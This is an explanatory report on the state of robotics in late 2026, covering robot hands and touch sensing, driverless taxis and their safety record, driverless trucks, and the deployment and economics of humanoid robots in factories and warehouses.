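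So Brooks was wrong if he meant that robots without touch couldn't do the tasks on Holson's first list, but he may still be right that they can't match human speed and reliability. Figure's success with pretraining on human video doesn't settle this, because it involved toys, towels and duvets, and touch matters least for soft or loose objects. A fair test would train the same robot on the same rigid assembly job with and without touch, and keep adding demonstrations to see whether the gap closes. Yu and colleagues ran a small version of this test with a single amount of data.

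Good touch data is hard to collect. Holson describes touch sensors as more expensive, more delicate and much less developed than cameras. Brooks singles out a method from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as promising. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. When they move their fingers, the robot's fingers move too. They feel resistance at the joints, and sensors on the robot hand record the contact. The recording pairs each movement with the contact sensed by the robot hand, which a video of human hands can't do.

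According to the Hindustan Times article, the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, but they are less sensitive. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, notes that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Brooks, however, says that nobody has built jointed fingers with enough strength, toughness and working life for real industrial use, and that the most common robot hand is still two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

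More fingers also make a hand harder to operate. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot with a 22-joint hand and a simple two-finger gripper, and he used the gripper for most remotely controlled tasks. When people can't control a hand well, they produce poor demonstrations for the robot to learn from. This helps to explain why Physical Intelligence won ten medals with grippers but failed the tasks involving the sleeve and the orange.

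### Fifteen minutes of memory

Robots' best demonstrations are of jobs that take a person a few minutes at most. Understanding AI's examples of work that takes hours are rebuilding a car engine and assembling kitchen cabinets. Even the two tasks Holson labelled long-horizon in his second list, frying an egg and taking out the rubbish, took him less than five minutes each.

One limit is what a policy can remember. Physical Intelligence's most recent model, as of September 2026, can look back up to 15 minutes, which it does by compressing earlier observations into text. Storing the images instead would be expensive. Suppose a robot has three cameras, keeps one picture a second from each, and needs 256 tokens per picture. Fifteen minutes would then fill

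15 × 60 × 3 × 256 ≈ 690,000 tokens,

which the model would have to take into account every time it chose a movement. A sentence such as "attached the left front leg" needs about ten. It also leaves out that the screw felt loose, which may be the fact that matters an hour later.

Yet the Great Wall robots could work for 15 hours with a model whose memory covers 60 seconds, because a half-built wall shows what remains to be done. Yu and colleagues' system uses the same property. After each brick, it compares the structure's outline in the camera image with the expected outline, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. If the result is high enough, the robot goes on to the next brick. After an interruption, the system can identify from the image which step it had reached.

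A robot needs memory when its surroundings don't show what has already happened. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes three such tasks among its ten for a low-cost robot arm. In one, the robot has to press a button a given number of times. The button looks the same after each press, so a policy that uses only the current observation can't determine when to stop. The demonstrations show one or three presses, and the harder test requires two, four or five, to test whether the policy has learned to count or has only copied a rhythm. House wiring has many such cases. Once a cable is inside a wall, its two ends don't show which room it leads to, and a closed junction box doesn't show whether every terminal inside is tight.

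Joining short skills together creates other problems even with perfect memory. Each skill starts where the last one stopped, which may be a situation its training didn't cover. Yu and colleagues found that their robot tended to fail late in longer builds. They suspect that bricks it hadn't pressed fully into place made later ones harder to fit. The robot couldn't easily trace such a failure to its cause, which was several steps back and covered by other bricks.

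Théophile Gervet of Genesis AI told Understanding AI that he isn't worried about long tasks. He thinks robotics companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes and leave long-range planning to companies that make general AI models. Understanding AI doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly, because what people learn during one part of a job often makes them change the rest. An electrician who feels the drill hit a pipe has to choose a new route for the cable. A planner that receives only a report that the drilling failed would probably have the robot drill the same hole again.

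## Driving without a human at the wheel

Driving uses three controls, for steering, power and braking, and the car should touch nothing but the road. Driverless cars therefore avoid the contact problems that make assembly so hard, but they still arrived years later than their developers had promised. By late 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways. Much of the delay came from unusual situations, which took far longer to handle reliably than ordinary driving.

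### Promised dates

In January 2026, Rodney Brooks reviewed a 2017 chart of twenty predictions by senior executives about when self-driving cars would arrive. Eighteen of the predicted dates had passed, the earliest about seven years before. Brooks found that none of those eighteen predictions had come true, even late. Some of the executives had retracted their predictions.

That verdict is harsh partly because the goal has changed. In 2017, "self-driving car" meant a car that would take its owner wherever they asked, with no further human input. Today it usually means a taxi service in a limited area. Waymo opened one to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

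Brooks's own 2018 list included these predictions about driverless taxis.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, with remote staff |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, but with its own fleet |
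| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Well short of 50 |
| Driverless taxis in one major city that stop wherever the passenger wants | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service comes close |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet due |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable district | 2027 (and by 2031) | Brooks knows of no city considering it, except perhaps Singapore |

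Brooks's 2032 prediction came closest to failing. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this in San Francisco", eight years early. He doesn't count it, partly because it has remote staff and partly because Waymo often chooses where to pick him up and drop him off, which his prediction's wording rules out. If services with remote staff count, Waymo also beat his 2021 date.

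In July 2026 Brooks relaxed that standard for the 50-city prediction by counting services with remote staff, and still declared himself right 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and couldn't then quintuple in 2027. Waymo had reached 15 metropolitan areas by November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). It would now have to more than triple in a year to reach 50, so the prediction still looks safe, though by a smaller margin.

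### Waymo, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo's weekly rides have grown tenfold since May 2024, when it gave about 50,000 a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reported that the company was aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, a target it will probably miss. In California, its largest market with published data, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, and the company doesn't yet make a profit.

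Zoox, an Amazon company, uses vehicles built without a steering wheel. In January 2026 it was offering free rides to people it had approved in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Brooks wrote in July that its San Francisco area had grown but that the service was still not really open to the public.

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in mid-2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there would be 500 cars in the city by the end of the year. A month later he said the fleet would double, which meant about 60. Musk also wanted the service to be in six more urban areas by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them in time. Brooks concluded in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment.

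Brooks now looks too pessimistic about Tesla. Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, and San Antonio residents have been able to hail one since 9 November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers, though, and Tesla serves only Texas and Florida. Tesla also launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi, in Austin, and federal safety officials opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

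### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from one million in early 2023. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same parts of the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
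| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo did the analysis, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. It publishes the data, and its method has passed peer review. The company adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upwards because roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

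Insurance claims give a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re made with Waymo's collaboration, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Against drivers of new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

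The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 that were front-to-rear, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo, and even a perfect driver can't prevent all of those. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file the federal reports, without using mileage, and its intersection results agree with those of the mileage studies.

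Raw crash counts can make Waymo look more dangerous than it is because they don't account for miles driven. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but Waymo also drives most of the state's driverless miles. Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

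These figures show that Waymo is much safer than the average driver on the city streets it serves. They don't show how it compares with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers drive. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison.

### How many miles it takes to show safety

In 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and 1.3 million autonomous miles, the research organisation RAND calculated how much driving it would take to prove such cars safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, that chance has to fall to 5%, so

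n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to make the case for their safety, and a single death would mean driving further. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would make the same case about injuries.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles. The company's published figures, which combine deaths with serious injuries, imply about three such crashes over that distance, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even if Waymo has been lucky and its true average over that distance is eight or nine, that is still less than a sixth of the human figure.

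For deaths alone the evidence is much weaker, since human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three over the same distance. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means

96 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they would need more than 40 years to drive enough miles for a reliable estimate of their death rate. Safer cars would need even longer because they would be involved in fewer deaths. Waymo would also replace its software many times in that period, so the early miles would be weak evidence of how safe the latest cars were.

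Tesla's claim that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries means little without the number of miles they have driven, because human drivers average only one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. The claim also excludes injuries in crashes that were someone else's fault, which Waymo counts.

### Rare situations

A driving program can be far too dangerous for public service and still give an impressive demonstration. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, on simulated roads. The simulator gave the program the exact position of every object, so it never had to recognise them. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, around 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A car with that record could give dozens of five-mile demonstration rides before its first crash.

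Most miles are routine, and developers can collect plenty of examples of them. The remaining problems form what engineers call a long tail, a great many kinds of situation that are each uncommon but together turn up constantly in a large fleet. Waymo has been working through them in public:

- **Floods.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.
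- **School buses.** Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.
- **Deliveries.** Brooks once stood in front of a Waymo three times to stop it from squeezing past a lorry while the driver unloaded a nine-foot pallet. He thinks any human driver would have turned round.
- **Roadworks.** In May 2026 Waymo withdrew from freeways after several cars had driven into closed construction zones. It reported more than a dozen such cases to federal regulators in June.

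*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo changed its software and returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the earlier corrections had not worked, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with people at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends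 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo's cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If they handled 99.9% of these trips correctly, they would still make about ten mistakes a day. At one mistake per million trips, they would make one about every 100 days. Regulators and the public notice each mistake, and one that endangers a road crew matters more to them than thousands of uneventful trips. The ban is therefore compatible with the crash record, especially as the crash comparison leaves out freeways.

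### Help from a distance

Waymo relies on people to handle some rare situations, and Brooks identifies three groups of these workers. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at a car's camera images and give it instructions, such as to ignore a dark traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers, whom Waymo pays around $20 a job through an app called Honk, close doors that passengers have left open.

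The remote staff answer questions that the car's software can't settle, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Some home robots, by contrast, have operators who guide them through chores. A remote driver would have to react within a fraction of a second over a mobile connection, but advice can usually wait because the car stops until it gets an answer. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need this help. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles, but that is hearsay. The frequency matters a great deal to whether driverless taxis can be cheaper than ordinary ones.

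This arrangement fails when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes half a minute. Eight or nine people can handle that. If something makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 100 people.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights, and the requests piled up. Drawing on a Fast Company investigation, GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* reports that Waymos stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively.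 This would reduce the need for staff in the next blackout, but not in an emergency that nobody has planned for.

### City by city

In 2018, Waymo became the first company allowed to test self-driving cars in California without a human driver, according to *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018). Sixty other companies had permission to test with a driver, but most never ran a public service. Cruise, owned by General Motors, led the field for a time. General Motors suspended Cruise's service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and closed it a year later.

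Even a company with a working service has to repeat much of the work in each new place. Waymo planned to map city streets and test with specialist drivers before launching in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service, Sierra Daily News reports. Companies there also need approval to expand an existing service area. Weather limits the choice of cities too. Waymo's most northerly service is in Denver, and its safety data include almost no driving in snow.

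Driving habits and road layouts also differ between cities. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy reached its destination in 42% of the scenes. The usual remedy is to record local drivers and retrain the policy, which is slow and expensive.

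Wang and colleagues instead built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Copies of the Boston policy drove all the cars and learned by reinforcement learning, as the running robots did. Each car gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. It was also penalized for straying too far from the Boston policy, so that it kept driving like a person. The success rate rose above 90% without any recordings of Singapore drivers. However, the scenes last only nine seconds, and the experiment doesn't test whether the policy could drive from camera images in a new city, because it receives the positions of nearby cars directly.

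### Language models and driving

Waymo had its California permit four years before ChatGPT and its first public service two years before, so language models can't explain how driverless taxis began, though they might have helped with the expansion since 2023. Wang and colleagues report two related uses. The British company Wayve has shown that a large foundation model can drive in a new city without local training data if the city resembles those in its training data, but it needs local recordings where traffic is very different. A research system called LLaDA uses a language model to read a place's traffic code and correct plans that would break it. This works for written rules but is less useful for judging how to take an awkward junction, which no traffic code describes.

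Neither example includes a measured gain in how soon a service opened or how safely it ran. Waymo's rides rose tenfold as foundation models spread, but over the same period the company also received $5.6 billion in new funding and permission to serve larger areas. The one large measured improvement here, from 42% to over 90% in Singapore, came from practice in simulation.

### Trucks

The 2016 survey forecast that a truck driver's job could be automated by about 2027, which is now close. Texas has allowed driverless freight since 2017. California opened its roads to driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds only on 28 April 2026, and companies still need permits, according to the California State Assembly (2026).

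The developer Aurora plans to put another 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030. Its fleet would have to multiply by roughly 3.5 each year for four years, starting from about 200. Waymo's rides grew about threefold a year over two years, with far more evidence behind its service. Opposition could also slow Aurora. A drivers' association and a safety group objected when federal regulators let driverless trucks stopped on the shoulder use warning beacons on the cab.

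Long-distance trucks spend most of their time on highways, which have no pedestrians or cyclists but do have the construction zones that Waymo's cars failed to handle. A heavy truck also takes longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash. The survey's date of 2027 is still plausible for hauling freight between depots on selected routes, but it looks too early for the full job, which includes city streets, loading docks, securing the cargo and dealing with breakdowns.

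## Humanoid robots in factories and warehouses

Makers of humanoid robots want them to lift and carry goods in factories and warehouses. None of the researchers' survey tasks covers this work, so the dated forecasts come from the companies that build the robots and from market analysts. Tesla expected to have several thousand humanoids doing useful work by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 it had none in regular use. Other companies have put small numbers of humanoids to work. Fewer than a fifth of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses.

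### Tesla's dates for Optimus

In July 2024, Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots, called Optimus, in low production for its own use in 2025. He also hoped for high production for other companies (Morris, 2024, *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*) in 2026, about a year later than his previous date (Electrek, 2024).

In January 2025 Musk raised his targets, saying that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year and that he was confident several thousand would be doing useful things by December. A year later he admitted that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

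| Target set | What Tesla was aiming for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | One to two thousand robots working in its factories by 2025 | None in material use in January 2026 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | Outside deliveries now expected around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Outside estimates run from a few hundred to nearly 1,000 |
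| 2025 | 5,000 robots that year and 50,000 in 2026 | Tesla moved mass production to the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Production under way before the end of 2026 | Met: Tesla announced the start on 21 October |
| April 2026 | Optimus useful outside Tesla in 2027 | Not yet due, but Musk has ruled out large-scale sales that year |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

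*Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025) gives the targets of 5,000 and 50,000, and TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026) gives the April date. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports the latest date for outside deliveries. In early 2024, other companies could expect to buy an Optimus in under two years, but nearly three years later they still have about a year to wait.

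Tesla has not published how many robots it built in 2025. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) cites a report of a few hundred by August. The consultancy Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had made close to 1,000 before it halted production. Even the highest of these figures is about a tenth of what Tesla planned in January 2025.

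The target Tesla met concerned its own production line. Musk was also more cautious about output in 2026 and declined to give a number. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) quotes him as saying that production would move as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". If each part had a 99.99% chance of being ready on time, and delays were independent, there would be only a 37% chance that all 10,000 were ready on time.

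*Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports a new target of 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, which returns to the earlier style. Tesla delivered about 37,000 cars a week in the third quarter, so meeting the target would mean making more than half as many robots as cars within about a year. According to 易, the hands remain the hardest part of the hardware, and Tesla still has to improve the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and working life.

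Tesla's first Optimus robots will collect training data instead of doing productive work. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) assigns them to an "Optimus Academy", which 易 says is planned to hold 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Tesla could therefore build thousands of robots without showing that anyone has a use for them.

### Who buys humanoids

Analysts raised their forecasts as Tesla's dates slipped. In April 2026 the market research firm IDC forecast that makers would ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026). By September it had raised that to more than 750,000 (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). The increase followed a rapid rise in shipments. Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped in all of 2025 (Ngo, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, 2026), and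 every research firm's total for the first half of 2026 is higher.

The firms disagree about the details. The table combines figures from IDC, Counterpoint Research (2026) and Smart Analytics Global. IDC's figures are taken from TechNode and from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's are from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

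| First half of 2026 | IDC | Counterpoint | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | Nearly 25,000 | Over 22,000 | About 19,100 |
| By AgiBot, of Shanghai | Over 8,600 | About 9,700 | 8,400 |
| By Unitree, of Hangzhou | About 5,000 | Over 7,000 | 5,900 |
| Main uses | 69% to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres | Over 60% for entertainment, data production and research | Over 70% industrial and commercial |

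The figures in the last row may conflict because the firms classify the same robots differently. Counterpoint puts about 19% of shipments in service and guidance, such as reception desks and shops, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics, for a total of 37%. A firm that also counted robots rented out for shows as "commercial" could easily get above 70%. Counterpoint's finer breakdown is more useful here, and implies that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months.

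Manufacturers install far more conventional robots than humanoids. Market Business News reports that the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, or about 300,000 every six months, roughly 75 for each humanoid that went into a factory or warehouse in early 2026.

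Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids in IDC's count. Fortune (2026), citing Morgan Stanley, reports that many of the 2025 orders in China came from state-owned companies, for power plants, data centres or entertainment. The Chinese government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble, since the country had more than 140 humanoid makers and few established uses for their products. Purchases by state companies may reflect industrial policy as much as the value of the robots' work, so they are weak evidence of what a private factory would pay for.

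In August 2026, Counterpoint expected humanoid robot pilots in both services and industry to move into mass deployment in the second half of the year. By December, it had seen mass deployment in theme parks, tourist sites, pharmacies and reception work. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at one theme park operator by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Counterpoint now expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

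Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first three quarters, so its forecast of 50,000 for the year looks likely to hold. To grow from 50,000 to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030, shipments would have to nearly double every year for four years. That is slower than their recent growth, but theme parks and laboratories probably can't use that many robots, so the forecast depends on factories, warehouses and shops. The bank RBC's estimate of $9 trillion by 2050 is a "total addressable market", meaning what customers would spend if everyone who could use the product bought it, rather than a forecast of actual spending.

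### Sheet metal and medicine boxes

BMW's pilot in Spartanburg, South Carolina, produced the most detailed figures on a humanoid's factory work. Over ten months in 2025, Figure 02, an earlier robot from Figure, positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped to produce more than 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car. If the robot worked every weekday, it ran for about six hours a day.

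Those numbers show that a humanoid can keep doing a simple job for months. They don't include how often the robot dropped or misplaced a part or how often a person had to step in, and a factory manager would need to know both before replacing a worker.

In May 2026 a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot move boxes from a shelf to a chute for delivery workers in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took around 40 seconds per box, or 90 boxes an hour, and Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot also had to train the robot on every new product the warehouse stocked. IT之家 reports that some of Galbot's pharmacy projects have since moved from trials to daily operation, and that constant stock changes and round-the-clock opening expose failures that laboratory tests miss.

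Several other companies have also deployed humanoids. Electrek reported in April that Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, was working commercially in customers' warehouses and at a Toyota plant in Ontario. Boston Dynamics was shipping its Atlas to Hyundai's factories and planned a plant that could make 30,000 a year. AgiBot's robots load machines and do assembly work for makers of electronics and car parts. UBTECH's Walker S robots work mainly in car and electronics factories. The company has raised its 2026 target for them from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year.

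On a call with investors in July, Musk said that there was "no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks" and that Optimus would be the first, according to a transcript from AllMind. He has an interest in playing down rivals, and Figure's test in 30 homes came two months later. But his remark fits factory work in 2026, where each robot does one narrow job that its makers prepared it for.

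### A failure every hour and a half

Making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, according to the Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. We can quantify the difference using the BMW robot's pace. Suppose a robot moves 72 parts an hour and has the same probability of moving each part successfully, independent of the others.

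| Success rate per part | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Chance of a shift with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 minutes | 29 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 1.4 hours | 6 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 14 hours | 0.6 | 56% |
| 99.99% | 139 hours | 0.06 | 94% |

How much output a factory loses when a robot fails depends on what else has to stop. The BMW pilot's 30,000 cars in 1,250 hours works out to one car every two and a half minutes, or 192 in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, the robot would fail about six times a shift. If each failure stopped the whole line for five minutes, the factory would lose about 12 cars, or 6% of its output. At 99.9% it would lose about one car. Factories usually reduce such losses by keeping a small stock of parts between stations, so that a short stop in one place doesn't halt the rest, but six failures a shift would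 often use up that stock.

Failures add up over the steps of a longer job, as they do when a robot clears a table. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes all 20 only 36% of the time.

A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again does much better. If p is the chance that a step works and d is the chance that the robot notices a failure and can retry it once, the step succeeds with probability

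p + (1 − p)·d·p.

If a robot completes each step 95% of the time, notices every failure and retries once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and a 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. If it notices only 80% of its failures, the job succeeds about 79% of the time. Teaching a robot to recognise a failed grasp can therefore help more than making its grasps slightly better. Rodney Brooks's rule of thumb is that going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes ten years of steady improvement, and retries might shorten that. Retrying works if the robot left a part in the bin, but not if it bent a panel or smashed a bottle.

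Robots also wear out. Repeated bending eventually breaks their wires, and Reflex, a Brooklyn company, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times. If moving one part bends a wire ten times, a robot working at the BMW pace would reach 20 million bends after about 28,000 hours, or a little over three years of non-stop work.

### Why the best jobs are already taken

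Teaching a robot a specific task still takes a lot of effort, and Understanding AI notes that conventional automation has already solved most of the tasks worth that effort.

A humanoid can be cheaper than both a human worker and a dedicated machine, but only at intermediate volumes, as an example with invented costs shows. A worker who costs $30 an hour and handles 150 items an hour costs $0.20 per item. A dedicated machine costs $300,000 to design and install, then $0.02 per item to run. A humanoid costs $0.10 per item to run, plus an upfront cost to train it for the job.

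| Cost of training for the job | Total items for which the humanoid is cheapest |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100,000 to 3.6 million |
| $50,000 | 500,000 to 3.1 million |
| $150,000 | 1.5 million to 1.9 million |
| $250,000 | None |

Below the range, there aren't enough items to cover the cost of training, so the worker is cheaper. Above it, there are enough items to pay for the dedicated machine. As training gets more expensive, the range shrinks from both ends and disappears at about $167,000, because any job large enough to justify that much training is also large enough to justify the faster machine.

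The BMW job was to put the same few kinds of part in the same places thousands of times a week, which is close to the work that suits conventional arms. Galbot's warehouse work involves more variety, since a warehouse may stock thousands of products and sell few of each. At the costs above, the robot saves $0.10 per box, so a product that sells 5,000 boxes in total can repay at most $500 of training. The robot therefore has to learn each new box very cheaply or handle it without training on it.

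Companies care so much about robots that can handle new objects and places because a robot that could learn a job from a spoken explanation or a single demonstration would be the cheapest option for a huge number of small, varied jobs that engineers would never automate. Generalisation is therefore an economic requirement for humanoids as well as a research goal. Cutting the cost of training them would create more factory jobs for them than making them faster at jobs they already know.

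### Working near people

For its pilot, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. The barriers reduce the advantage of a human shape, since a humanoid is supposed to fit into a workplace built for people without changes to it. They also make each failure more disruptive, because a person has to stop the robot before going in to pick up a dropped part.

A robot strong enough for heavy labour can hurt anyone it hits, and the energy of the impact grows with the square of its speed. A 5 kg arm moving at 2 metres a second has 10 joules of kinetic energy. Slowing it to 1 metre a second cuts that to 2.5 joules but also roughly halves the robot's output.

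A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, whereas a factory arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and stay where it is. If a 70 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10 kg sack dropped from more than five metres. A wheeled base can simply stop, and Brian Heater, an editor at the Association for Advancing Automation, told TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* that many companies were considering wheels instead of legs. Galbot has launched a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy factory loads. Heater also said that leading companies were working on a standard for robots that work beside people without a fence. Until factories have a standard they trust, pilots will mostly take place behind barriers.

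### What cheaper robots would change

The optimistic argument is that humanoids are getting cheaper so quickly that they don't have to be very good. IDC's average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. A $30,000 robot that lasts three years at two shifts a day, or 12,000 hours, costs $2.50 an hour to own, far less than a worker. But the robot also needs someone to look after it and may work more slowly than a person. The cost of getting one worker-hour of work out of it is

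C = (r + w/N) ÷ s,

where r is the robot's cost per hour, w the hourly cost of the person in charge, N the number of robots that person looks after, and s the robot's speed compared with a worker's. Take w = $30 and s = 0.5.

| Price of the robot | One person for 2 robots | One person for 5 robots | One person for 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $89,000 | $45 | $27 | $21 |
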